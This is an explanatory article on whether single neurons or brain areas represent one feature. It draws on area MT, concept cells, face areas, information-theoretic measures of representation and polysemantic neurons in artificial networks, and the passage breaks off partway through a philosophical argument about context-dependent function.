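# Does a Neuron or a Brain Area Represent One Feature? Mixed Tuning in the Brain and in Artificial Networks

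## What it means to say that a neural unit represents a feature

In neuroscience, a part of the brain represents a feature when its activity stands for some property of the world, such as an object's direction of motion or its distance. This part, or unit, can be a single nerve cell or a whole region of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neuroscientists often pair units with features one to one. For example, they call the middle temporal area (MT), a small region of the primate visual cortex, the brain's motion area, and they speak of "face cells" and "place cells". Researchers have tried the same pairing with neurons in artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind today's language models.

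In both fields, however, units often respond to more than one feature. Most MT neurons carry a signal about depth as well as motion, and many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Experiments can show what such a unit responds to, but whether it represents one feature, several, or none by itself also depends on what "represent" means.

### Neurons, tuning and area MT

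A neuron communicates by firing, or sending brief electrical pulses called spikes to other neurons. Most vision experiments treat a neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes per second, as its response. When an experimenter places a fine electrode beside a neuron in an animal's visual cortex and moves a spot of light around a screen, the light usually changes the firing rate only within one patch of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field.

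Inside the receptive field, a neuron's response also depends on the properties of the stimulus. A tuning curve plots the neuron's average response against one of these properties. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station's frequency. Their classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats and found neurons that fired most for an edge at one orientation and less as the edge turned away from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve. A flat curve would mean that the response gives no information about orientation. With a bell-shaped curve, edges tilted ten degrees to either side of the preferred orientation produce the same firing rate, so telling them apart requires a comparison with other neurons.

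Kriegeskorte and Wei warn against mistaking the tuning curve for a mechanism. The curve describes how a neuron's average response varies with one property. It leaves out the surrounding scene, what the animal saw a moment ago and the state of the rest of the network, all of which can alter the neuron's firing.

A cortical area is a patch of cortex that differs from its neighbours in its cell structure, connections, map of the visual field or neuronal responses. At the beginning of the twentieth century, anatomists recognised only three such areas in the visual cortex of primates, according to Born and Bradley (2005), *Structure and Function of Visual Area MT*. Two groups discovered MT at roughly the same time and published in 1971. Dubner and Zeki swept a bar of light in different directions across the receptive fields of neurons in anaesthetised macaques, and found that the neurons fired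 strongly for some directions and weakly for others. Allman and Kaas recorded from rows of electrodes across the whole cortex of owl monkeys and found an area whose neurons responded better to drifting bars than to flashed spots. The area coincided with a patch of dense myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, which later helped laboratories confirm that they were recording from the same place. Zeki named the area V5, and both names are still in use.

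A neuron's preferred direction is the direction of motion that makes it fire most. MT neurons have receptive fields roughly ten times as wide as those in V1, and together they map the opposite half of the visual field.

Binocular disparity is the small difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images. It arises for objects nearer or farther than the point of gaze because the eyes look from slightly different places, and the brain can use it to judge depth. An experimenter measures a disparity tuning curve much as they would a direction tuning curve, but keeps the motion the same and changes the offset between the left and right eyes' images. Born and Bradley list position on the retina, direction, speed, disparity and size as the main stimulus properties that influence an MT neuron's response.

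### Artificial neurons and activity space

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The output is the neuron's activation, the counterpart of a biological neuron's firing rate. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network does its task well, so nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will respond to.

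Researchers can look for a neuron's tuning by feeding the network many inputs and noting which ones raise the neuron's activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

The word "feature" can also mean a part of the network itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features: single neurons, directions in a layer's activity, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. In neuroscientists' usage, a feature is something such as a quotation mark, which a neuron may or may not represent. This usage is safer for comparing brains with networks, because calling the neuron itself a feature assumes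 an answer to the question the experiment was meant to test.

Artificial networks arrange their neurons in layers. A layer's response to an input x is a list of activations, one per neuron, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes as a vector a(x). This vector corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If a layer has three neurons with activations of 0.2, 0 and 1.5, its activity is the point (0.2, 0, 1.5). The firing rates of n biological neurons likewise give a point in an n-dimensional space, and the point moves as the stimulus changes.

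Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this with two neurons whose responses rise and fall like sine waves as a stimulus rotates, a quarter of a cycle apart. For an angle θ that runs through a full circle, their responses could be

r₁ = 1 + cos θ and r₂ = 1 + sin θ.

As θ increases from 0 to 360 degrees, the point (r₁, r₂) traces a circle. The first neuron's response alone doesn't determine the angle, since it is 1.5 at both 60 and 300 degrees. Each angle corresponds to a different point on the circle, so the angle can be determined from the two responses together.

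In this space, saying that one neuron represents one feature means that a change in the feature moves the point along that neuron's axis, and nothing else does. A feature could also move the point along a slanted line, called a feature direction, changing the activity of many neurons a little each. Rotating the whole set of points can change every neuron's tuning curve while keeping all the distances between the points the same. Two populations can therefore separate the same stimuli equally well even if only one of them has neurons tuned to single features.

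### Responding to a feature, responding only to it, and being of use

Saying that an MT neuron represents direction of motion can mean that its firing changes with direction, that its firing changes with direction and nothing else, or that the rest of the brain relies on this firing when the animal judges or follows a moving object. These claims need different evidence, and either of the last two can be true without the other. A neuron could respond only to direction without affecting what the animal does, and the animal could judge direction using neurons that also respond to depth.

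In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested whether researchers draw such distinctions when they use the word "represent". They recruited 736 participants and analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read short accounts of experiments in which some part of the brain reacted to pictures of faces, then rated six descriptions of the result on a seven-point scale. The neuroscientists and psychologists readily accepted that the brain activity responded to the faces or carried information about them. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the faces, although a very large majority of participants said elsewhere in the survey that cognition involves representations.

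It made little difference whether the account described a single neuron or a whole area. Psychologists were somewhat more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces than when it responded to both faces and houses, but the difference among neuroscientists was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). Evidence that a wider network used the response had no detectable effect on the use of "represents". Favela and Machery take the results as a sign that the concept is imprecise. Respondents with a clear standard might also have chosen the middle of the scale because the short description gave them too little information to apply it, but that would not explain why extra information about how the response was used had so little effect on their answers.

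### Four measures

Pohl, Walker and colleagues propose four "conceptual dimensions" of representation to replace the single loose word "represent" (*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Nature Reviews Neuroscience, 2026). They write s for the feature of interest, n for any other feature, and r for the neural response. Three of the dimensions have formulas that use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, which is one bit for two equally likely values and two bits for four. The mutual information I between two variables is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. A vertical bar means "given", so H(r|s) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the feature is known.

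Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity starts from the same mutual information and divides it by the variability of the response. It is the share of the response's ups and downs that the feature accounts for:

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Invariance concerns the variation in the response that remains after one has fixed the feature of interest. It is 1 if the other feature explains none of this variation and 0 if it explains all of it:

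invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

The remaining dimension, functionality, is whether later stages of the brain use the response as a source of information about s.

Suppose dots on a screen move left or right and lie near or far, with all four combinations equally likely. A noiseless neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for left and near, 20 for left and far, 30 for right and near, and 40 for right and far. Direction has an entropy of one bit and the response has an entropy of two. Each firing rate occurs with only one direction, so the response removes all uncertainty about direction, and sensitivity to direction is 1/1 = 1. Specificity to direction is 1/2 = 0.5, because direction accounts for one of the response's two bits and depth accounts for the other. Given the direction, one bit of variability remains in the response and depth explains all of it, so invariance to depth is 1 − 1/1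 = 0.

The numbers are the same for depth, with an invariance to direction of 0, so they give no reason to call the unit a direction neuron rather than a depth neuron. If the feature is instead the pair of direction and depth, the mutual information rises to two bits and specificity is 2/2 = 1. Pohl and colleagues make the general point that a response with mixed selectivity, meaning sensitivity to several features, is specific only to their combination.

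A unit can have low specificity because it mixes features or because it is noisy. For example, a noisy neuron that ignores depth might fire randomly at either 10 or 20 spikes per second for leftward motion and at either 30 or 40 for rightward motion. Its specificity to direction is again 0.5, because of the noise, but its invariance to depth is 1. An experimenter therefore needs both measures to find out whether a unit responds to only one feature.

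Sensitivity is rarely perfect in practice either. A neuron might fire at 10 spikes per second when neither direction nor depth matches its tuning, at 20 when one of them does, and at 30 when both do. A rate of 20 could then mean the right direction at the wrong depth or the reverse, so the neuron's sensitivity to direction falls to 0.5.

| Unit and experiment | Sensitivity to direction | Specificity to direction | Invariance to depth |
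|---|---|---|---|
| Four firing rates, direction and depth both vary | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same unit, only direction varies | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Noisy unit that ignores depth, both vary | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three firing rates, both vary | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

The second row shows how much the scores depend on which features the experimenter varied. If all the dots are near, the neuron with four firing rates fires only at 10 or 30 spikes per second, and direction explains all the variation in its response. Its specificity to direction rises to 1 although the neuron has not changed. The formula for invariance then divides zero by zero, but with a little noise in the response it would give a perfect 1, because a depth that never changes cannot explain any variation. If speed also took two values and each of the eight combinations of direction, depth and speed had its own firing rate, specificity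 to direction would instead drop to one third.

Features that vary together cause a different error. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for the brain's representation of an apple's ripeness that uses only apples that turn red as they ripen. A response to colour would then look like a response to ripeness. To avoid this, researchers can include apples that stay green when ripe and test whether the response still carries information about ripeness among apples of one colour. Similarly, in the moving-dots example, a neuron that responds only to depth would have a sensitivity to direction of 1 if the near dots always moved left and the far dots always moved right.

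A finding of high specificity is therefore provisional, because another experimenter may vary something that the first held constant. Researchers also have some freedom in what they count as one feature. Any noiseless response becomes perfectly specific if the feature is defined to include enough properties, and "rightward motion at a near depth" might be a natural unit for an animal that has to catch moving prey. Pohl and colleagues report an ongoing dispute of this kind about number. Some recordings from the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, change with the size of the displayed items as well as their number, so some researchers have suggested that neurons there represent a blend of the two.

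### Use by the rest of the system

Functionality, unlike the others, has no formula, because whether a response is used is a question of cause and effect. Activity might spread from a region that matters for a decision to one that plays no part in it, and recordings from the second region would still carry information about the stimulus and predict the behaviour. Pohl and colleagues think the strongest evidence comes from changing the response directly while keeping the stimulus the same, and seeing whether behaviour or later processing changes too.

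Several findings show that information can be present without being used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Language models can also encode grammatical properties that they do not need for the task they were trained on.

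The neuron with four firing rates is one example. Its sensitivity is 1 for direction and 1 for depth. A later neuron that fires whenever its input exceeds 25 spikes per second would detect rightward motion. To distinguish depth, the later neuron would have to group 10 with 30 and 20 with 40, which no single threshold can do. For this reason, some researchers use only simple decoding methods, assuming that a single later neuron or layer could do the same.

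The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing one brain region involved in song disrupts zebra finches' singing at once, whereas permanent damage to the same region causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. In language models, removing a component can instead make it look less important than it was, because later components sometimes make up for part of the loss.

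## The view that each neuron or area represents one feature

The simplest account of representation in the brain pairs each unit with one feature. For neurons, this means that each cell signals one thing, such as an edge at a particular angle or a familiar face. For cortical areas, it means that each area represents one kind of feature, such as motion or colour. Many researchers have accepted both claims, which rest on different evidence.

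### Feature detectors

In the 1950s, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from the frog's retina and found cells that fired strongly when a small dot moved briefly within their receptive fields. Frogs flicked their tongues at the same dots, so the researchers suggested that the cells might be fly detectors. This work helped popularise the idea that one neuron or a small group could represent an important part of a scene, according to *Perceptual Context and the Nature of Neural Function* (Burnston, 2015), a philosophical study of how neuroscientists assign functions to brain areas.

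Hubel and Wiesel then proposed how the brain could build such detectors in stages. The orientation-tuned neurons they found in V1 included simple cells, which respond to an edge only at one position, and complex cells, which respond to it anywhere within a larger receptive field. They suggested that each simple cell receives input from cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and the cortex, whose receptive fields lie in a row. An edge along that row would excite all these cells at once and make the simple cell fire. Several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but different positions would then feed one complex cell.

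The complex cell keeps firing when the edge changes position, so its firing gives less information about where the edge is. Hubel and Wiesel thought that later areas might repeat this process with more complicated shapes, until a cell fired for a face wherever it appeared. They described their scheme as oversimplified, but by 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues had found neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys that responded best to faces or hands.

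In the same year, Barlow generalized findings of this kind into five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*. He held that understanding the nervous system requires studying interactions between individual cells, rather than anything larger or smaller, and that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. He thought that experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature (the pattern that makes it fire) to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings. He also proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and that a higher firing rate means greater certainty that the trigger feature is present.

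In Barlow's account, a scene activates a few neurons out of a great many, much as a sentence uses a few words from a large vocabulary. His account did not require a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. His claim about firing rates is harder to reconcile with bell-shaped tuning curves. If a neuron that prefers vertical edges fires at half its maximum rate, the edge may be faint and vertical or clear and tilted.

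Cognitive scientists call a model localist if each of its units stands for one concept, so that one can interpret a unit's activity without looking at the others. In a distributed model, each concept involves several units and each unit takes part in several concepts. A localist code is attractive because a later neuron could respond to a particular person through a connection from a single cell, and the brain could link two people in memory by strengthening one connection. The code would be fragile if each concept had only one neuron, but the brain could have many neurons that represent the same concept.

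### Concept cells

The best-known evidence for such neurons in people comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to find the source of their seizures. This region deep in the brain includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

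Patients first looked at an average of 94 pictures each of famous people, animals, objects and landmarks. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing whose picture had made at least one unit respond. A typical later session had 89 pictures of 14 people or things, and each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

The team recorded from 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", meaning the combined spikes of neighbouring cells that the analysis could not separate. Of these 993 units, 132 responded significantly to at least one picture, and on average these 132 responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

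In one patient, who saw 87 pictures, a neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It produced about five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after one of these photographs appeared, and was almost silent before the pictures and during most of the others. It did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman. A written name does not look like a face, so this neuron seems to have responded to Berry's identity rather than her appearance.

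Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether a unit responded consistently to one person by measuring how well its spike count separated pictures of that person from all other pictures. A score of 1 meant perfect separation and 0.5 meant chance. To pass, a unit had to score higher than it did on 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, although 21 of these were multi-units. Eight of the 51 responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object.

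These results show that some neurons respond to very different pictures of one person and to very few other pictures, but not that any neuron responds to one person only. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and a neuron responds to 50 of them. If a test includes one of the 50 and 13 other people or things picked at random, there is about a 94 per cent chance that it includes none of the remaining 49, so the neuron would appear to respond to only one. With 93 others, the chance is still about 63 per cent.

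Finding these neurons at all suggests that each responds to more than one thing. If each neuron responded to only one of 10,000 possible things, a random set of 94 pictures would include that thing less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers improved their odds by using famous faces and by choosing pictures after interviewing the patients, but they had only about half an hour for each session. They cited finding the neurons in so little time as a reason to think that each cell might represent more than one class of images, and they explicitly declined to claim that single neurons code uniquely for single people.

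Gabriel Kreiman, who took part in the study, later described the problem as a general one for vision research. In *What do neurons really want?*, Kreiman (2019) calculates that a black-and-white image of just 100 by 100 pixels can take about 10³⁰¹⁰ forms, so no experimenter can try them all. Researchers usually begin with natural images, or with stimuli that worked before or were found by chance. They learn which of these makes a neuron fire most, but some untested stimulus might make it fire more.

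Kreiman also warns against treating a neuron's response to a category as evidence that it represents the category's meaning. He trained a small artificial network to sort photographs into six categories, including fire ants, roses and sports cars, and it was right 78 per cent of the time. Its output units became selective for the categories, although it had learned about them only from labelled pictures. Responses to written names are therefore better evidence that neurons in the medial temporal lobe form an abstract representation than responses to photographs alone. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both an individual and the matching name.

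Recordings from patients have another limit. In a review of the book *Single Neuron Studies of the Human Brain*, Edmund Rolls points out that the brain tissue around the electrodes may not work normally.

### Neurons that respond to similar faces

A neuron that responds to two people might still represent one feature that they share. Previous studies had mostly looked for associations between people, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend not to represent sensory features, and that this suits them to a role in memory.

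*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (2025) complicates this view. Cao, Wang and colleagues showed twelve patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities and analysed 1,577 neurons. The firing of 155 neurons depended on who was in the photograph. Of these, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 responded to several, usually two or three.

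The researchers tested whether the celebrities who activated the same neuron looked alike by running all the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces. They used the network's activations to place each photograph on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the celebrities who activated the neuron fell within one region of the map. Faces within a neuron's region tended to share a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

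The regions also predicted responses to strangers' faces. Cao and colleagues recorded some of the same neurons while patients viewed photographs of people they did not know, and 26 neurons had regions that contained some of the new faces. On average, these neurons fired more for new faces inside their regions than for those outside, although the effect was small (d = 0.18, p = 0.0076). Neurons with a single region began to respond about 264 milliseconds after a face appeared, compared with 438 milliseconds for neurons that responded to one celebrity. Cao and colleagues suggest that the earlier-responding neurons form a step between representing how a face looks and representing who it is. The timing fits this idea but does not prove that one group provides input to the other.

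These findings partly support the one-feature view, since a neuron that appears to mix two unrelated people may respond to a single kind of face. But the other 60 multi-celebrity neurons had no such region. The researchers also had some patients rate how closely they associated the celebrities with one another. For 19 of the 62 neurons in this comparison, neither visual similarity nor association explained which people the neuron responded to. Some of these neurons may represent a shared feature that nobody measured, or they may respond to several unrelated people. The 53 neurons that appeared to respond to only one person might also respond to people who weren't tested, since the test included only 49 others.

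### Why areas need separate evidence

An area can represent several features even if each of its neurons represents only one. For example, a visual area might contain some neurons that respond only to motion and others that respond only to depth. Similarly, even if one hippocampal neuron responded only to Jennifer Aniston, the hippocampus as a whole would represent more than her, because its other neurons respond to other people, animals and places.

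An area can also represent one feature even if no single neuron in it does so reliably. For example, two neurons might respond to both the direction and the contrast of a moving pattern, with one firing most for motion up and to the left and the other for motion up and to the right. If the pattern moves straight up, both fire at 30 spikes per second at high contrast and 15 at low contrast. A change in either neuron's rate alone could come from a change in direction or in contrast. For directions between the two that the neurons respond to most, the ratio of their rates depends only on direction, so a later area that compares the rates can recover the direction.

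David Van Essen, one of the main developers of the theory of specialised visual areas, accepted that each area represents one feature but rejected Barlow's view of neurons. Because neurons respond to a range of similar stimuli, Van Essen preferred to call them filters, which let some information through, rather than detectors, which send a precise message. Burnston points out that an area that represents only motion fits the claim about areas whether it filters motion or detects it.

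### Specialised areas and the visual hierarchy

Semir Zeki built much of the case for specialised areas by comparing MT with a nearby area called V4. In 1974 he reported that neurons selective for direction were far more common in MT than in V1. John Maunsell and Van Essen reported in 1983 that most also preferred a particular speed. In both studies, none of the MT neurons responded selectively to the wavelength of light.

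V4 appeared to specialise in colour. The colour people see in a surface does not depend only on the wavelengths that reach the eye, so different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same. Zeki asked people to sort stimuli by colour, then showed the same stimuli to monkeys while he recorded from V4. Some neurons responded according to the wavelengths, as neurons in V1 do. Others responded to a colour such as red whatever mixture of wavelengths produced it. Zeki concluded that V4, unlike earlier areas, represents the colours people see.

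Daniel Felleman and Van Essen fitted such findings into a larger scheme in 1991, using published data on the connections between 32 cortical areas in macaques. The cortex has six layers, and they ordered the areas by the layers where connections begin and end. Forward connections, from a lower area to a higher one, end in layer 4, roughly in the middle, while backward connections end in the layers above and below it. They applied these rules to each pair of connected areas and arrived at a hierarchy of about ten levels.

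The same data showed that about 31 per cent of the possible connections between areas existed, and that most ran in both directions. This was a problem for the view, because an area that receives signals from so many others might be expected to mix their features. Felleman and Van Essen argued that a neuron could be affected by many things and still have a definite place in the hierarchy, because of the information it represents explicitly and what later areas do with it.

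### Motion blindness

Brain damage provided another argument for this view. In 1983, Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman, known as L.M., who could no longer see most movement after a stroke-like illness damaged the back of her brain on both sides. When she poured tea, the liquid looked frozen, and she could not tell when to stop. A car that had seemed far away was suddenly close. Her perception of colour and form was largely normal, as one would expect if a separate part of the brain handled motion.

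The damage included the region around the human counterpart of MT but extended beyond it, so we cannot tell from her case what MT does by itself. Researchers can remove MT more precisely in monkeys. Burnston reports that monkeys with complete MT lesions can relearn to detect motion within weeks, although not quite as well as before. Peter Schiller found in 1993 that damage to MT and damage to V4 each caused several problems, some of which were the same.

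Even a perfectly selective loss of motion vision would show only that the brain needs the damaged area to see motion. The area might also have contributed to depth perception, with other areas able to make up for its loss. Feature-specificity, the claim that a unit represents one kind of feature and no other, therefore needs evidence about what the area represents when it is intact.

### The fusiform face area

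In humans, the most disputed specialised area is one for faces. Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun reported it in 1997 after scanning volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of 15 people, they found a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to photographs of faces than of common objects. In further tests with smaller groups, the patch also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands. They named the patch the fusiform face area.

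James Haxby and colleagues objected in 2001 that an area's weaker responses may also carry information. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs and other objects, and compared the patterns of activity in two halves of each person's data. The patterns were consistent enough for the researchers to identify the category the person was looking at, even when they left out the places that responded most to that category. They could also distinguish between other kinds of object using only the places that responded most to faces. They concluded that the representations of faces and objects are widespread and overlapping.

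Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher replied in 2002 that patterns in the face area separated faces from other things well but were much worse at separating the other things from one another. Defenders of the face area can also question whether the brain uses these patterns. But the patterns still carry weak information about other objects, and anyone who claims strictly that the area represents only faces needs a reason to discount it.

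Each fMRI measurement combines the activity of many thousands of neurons, so scans alone cannot show whether a face area consists of face neurons. In 2006, Doris Tsao and colleagues used fMRI to find a face patch in monkeys and then recorded from its neurons with electrodes. Nearly all the neurons that responded to images were strongly selective for faces. This is about the strongest evidence for the one-feature view of both neurons and areas, but faces are a broad category, and face neurons can differ in which properties of a face affect them.

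### Absolutism and its two commitments

Burnston calls the assumption he finds behind claims like these "absolutism". An absolutist holds that every brain area has a single description that explains its activity in every context. The description might name a feature, as in "MT represents motion", or a task, as in the traditional view that Broca's area produces language. Burnston opposes absolutism, but he reconstructs in detail its most successful version, which he calls the modular functional hierarchy.

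Supporters of this theory are committed to feature-specificity, the claim that each area beyond the earliest stages explicitly represents one kind of feature. Burnston draws two conditions for explicit information from neuroscientists' writings. The information must differ from what is available in other areas, and the area must be able to extract it from its own inputs. Complex cells in V1 meet both conditions. They signal an edge's orientation regardless of its exact position, which simple cells do not, and they can extract this information by combining signals from simple cells.

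The theory also holds that later areas use what earlier areas represent. Each unit draws on the representations of units at earlier levels and supplies information to the next level. For example, neurons in MST, which receives input from MT, respond to more complicated movements such as expansion and rotation. On this theory, they compute these patterns from the simpler motion that MT represents. Without this second commitment, feature-specificity would list specialised areas without explaining how they produce vision together.

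Supporters had reasons to expect this specialisation. Van Essen and Edgar DeYoe compared the brain to a factory, which completes a large job by dividing it among specialised workshops. Andreas Bartels and Zeki argued that without separate areas, the brain would lose information about different properties of the same object. The view also appeals to researchers because, if an area always has the same function, they can use a finding from one experiment to predict the results of the next. If the function can vary, they may worry that another change of stimulus will overturn their findings.

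### Four defences against counterexamples

Visual areas often respond to features other than the one they are usually said to represent. Burnston identifies four ways that supporters of the hierarchy have explained such responses without giving up feature-specificity.

The input defence treats the extra feature as a cue that the area uses to work out its own feature. For example, some of the V4 neurons that Zeki recorded responded to wavelength rather than perceived colour. On this defence, V4 receives information about wavelength and uses it to calculate colour. The wavelength responses do not give V4 a second function, since V1 already carries that information.

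According to the output defence, an area that represents only one feature can seem to have several functions because other areas use its output for different purposes. MT supplies motion information to parietal areas, which help track where objects are going, and to the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. A connection between MT activity and eye movements would therefore not show that MT represents eye movements as well as motion.

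Under the modulation defence, other information changes the strength or details of a neuron's response without changing the feature it represents. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, for example, three circles with missing wedges seem to form the corners of a bright triangle. People see edges between the circles where there are none, and some V1 neurons respond as though the edges were there. These neurons respond about 25 milliseconds later than those in V2, the next area up, which suggests that V2 sends a signal back. A supporter can say that V2's signal about the whole figure changes the activity of V1 neurons, but that the neurons still represent edges.

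Maunsell and Van Essen reasoned similarly in 1983 when they found that many MT neurons preferred motion at a particular binocular disparity. They interpreted disparity as an influence on a motion signal rather than as a representation of movement in depth, because the neurons did not respond best to objects moving towards or away from the animal.

The remaining defence, differentiation, divides an area that represents two features into parts that represent one each. Robert Desimone and Stanley Schein found in 1987 that many V4 neurons respond to the length, width and orientation of a stimulus, and concluded that V4 was as much a form area as a colour area. DeYoe and Van Essen then argued that V4 receives information about form and colour in different subdivisions. If so, the anatomical map was too coarse, and a finer one would restore the match between places and features.

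Experiments can test each of these defences, although a critic might suspect that together they make the theory flexible enough to explain away anything. Differentiation requires separate groups of neurons, so it fails if the same neurons carry both features. Modulation requires the neurons to keep signalling one feature while the other affects how strongly or precisely they signal it. An appeal to inputs becomes less convincing if the area turns the supposed cue into new information and passes it on, because the cue would then meet the same standard as the feature the area is said to represent.

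The defences also limit what a low score on the measures from information theory can prove. A neuron whose firing depends on both direction and disparity has low specificity to direction, but a supporter of the hierarchy can accept this and still call disparity a modulating influence. A critic therefore has to show what the area does with the disparity signal.

### Attention and population codes

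Attention can change neurons' responses while the stimulus stays the same, which is a common reason for doubting that an area has a fixed function. Stefan Treue and Julio Martínez Trujillo measured this effect in MT in 1999. On average, a neuron's firing rose by about 10 per cent when the monkey attended to a place inside the neuron's receptive field, by 5 per cent when it attended to the neuron's preferred direction, and by 15 per cent when it did both.

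An increase like this need not change what the neuron represents. Suppose an MT neuron fires at 40 spikes per second for upward motion, 20 for motion 45 degrees away and 10 for motion 90 degrees away. A 10 per cent increase raises these rates to 44, 22 and 11. The neuron still prefers upward motion, and its tuning curve has the same shape. Attention would be a problem for absolutism if it made the area represent something other than motion, but a change in response strength fits the modulation defence. Some other studies found that attention also narrows tuning curves, but the neurons would still represent the same feature, only more precisely.

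In population coding, many neurons jointly carry a representation, so no single neuron is enough to identify a feature's value. This counts against a strict version of Barlow's doctrine, but not against specialised areas. Michael Shadlen and colleagues calculated in 1996 that about 100 weakly correlated MT neurons could account for monkeys' judgements of motion. In 2004, Gopathy Purushothaman and David Bradley proposed that the most informative neurons for fine distinctions are those that prefer directions close to the one on display or opposite to it. The two models differ in which neurons matter, but in both the population represents motion.

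To refute the modular hierarchy, critics therefore have to find an area that explicitly represents different features at different times, or an inseparable mixture of them, in a way that none of the four defences can explain. Evidence that responses vary or that neurons work together is not enough. Burnston argues that the recordings of depth signals in MT meet this standard and that an area's function depends on its context.

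## The view that an area's function depends on context

Contextualists agree with absolutists that cortical areas have distinct functions, but think no single description of an area's function holds in every context. On their view, MT might represent motion when a monkey watches drifting dots and depth when the dots are still.

Earlier critics of absolutism often rejected localized functions altogether. Between the 1920s and 1950, Karl Lashley trained animals on tasks such as running mazes and opening latched boxes, then removed pieces of their cortex. In the areas between the visual and motor cortex, small lesions had no effect on the learned behaviour, while large ones had very general effects. Lashley concluded that the cortex acts as a unit. Burnston calls this kind of view holism, and thinks Lashley and his opponents both assumed that if an area has a function of its own, it must have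 only one.

Some recent holists argue from complexity instead. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein hold that when the parts of a system constantly influence one another, scientists cannot explain its behaviour by assigning a function to each part. Burnston argues in *Getting over Atomism* that this conclusion follows only if functions have to be "intrinsic", meaning that one can describe what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system. Complexity does rule out intrinsic functions, but researchers can still divide a system into parts and describe what each does in a given context.

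Colin Klein illustrated the idea in 2012 with a diesel engine that has an engine brake. The pistons pump either way, but they drive the vehicle when the brake is off and slow it down when the brake is on. Klein suggested that researchers can infer which function an area is performing from its activity if they keep to one context. Burnston agrees that context matters but finds this proposal too modest, because it seems to confine every conclusion to the context of the experiment. Klein later proposed, in *Brain regions as difference-makers*, that brain scans can show which regions make a difference to a psychological process, as an alternative to treating the scans as evidence of where the process is located.

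### What counts as a context

Burnston defines a context as a situation with a particular set of properties that matter to the explanation. In vision experiments, these properties are mostly features of the stimulus, such as motion, colour, brightness and depth, and how they are combined. A stationary pattern with depth is one context, and a moving pattern whose parts differ in colour is another. The animal's task can also be part of the context, although Burnston says much less about it.

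Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, uses "context" more broadly, to mean everything around a part of the brain at a given time, including the signals the part receives, the chemicals that adjust its activity and the network it belongs to. Both philosophers exclude background conditions. For example, MT needs oxygen to work at all, but the presence of oxygen isn't one of the contexts that determine its function.

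Contextualism would be trivial if every small change in a stimulus made a new context. Burnston therefore counts a new type of context only when a combination of features produces a categorically different response. This risks being circular, because an area's function is bound to vary with context if a new context is defined by a change in function. Experimenters can avoid the circularity by describing how two stimuli differ before they record any responses, as when they compare moving dots with stationary ones. Burnston acknowledges having no complete method for counting contexts and leaves that to future research.

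### The argument from MT

Burnston's argument against absolutism has four main premises:

1. If absolutism is true of the visual cortex, each area beyond the earliest stages represents one kind of feature in every context.
2. MT represents motion in some contexts, depth in others, and sometimes both.
3. None of the four absolutist defences (input, output, modulation and differentiation) can reconcile MT's depth signals with the claim that it represents only motion.
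4. MT still differs from other areas in which features it represents and when it represents them.

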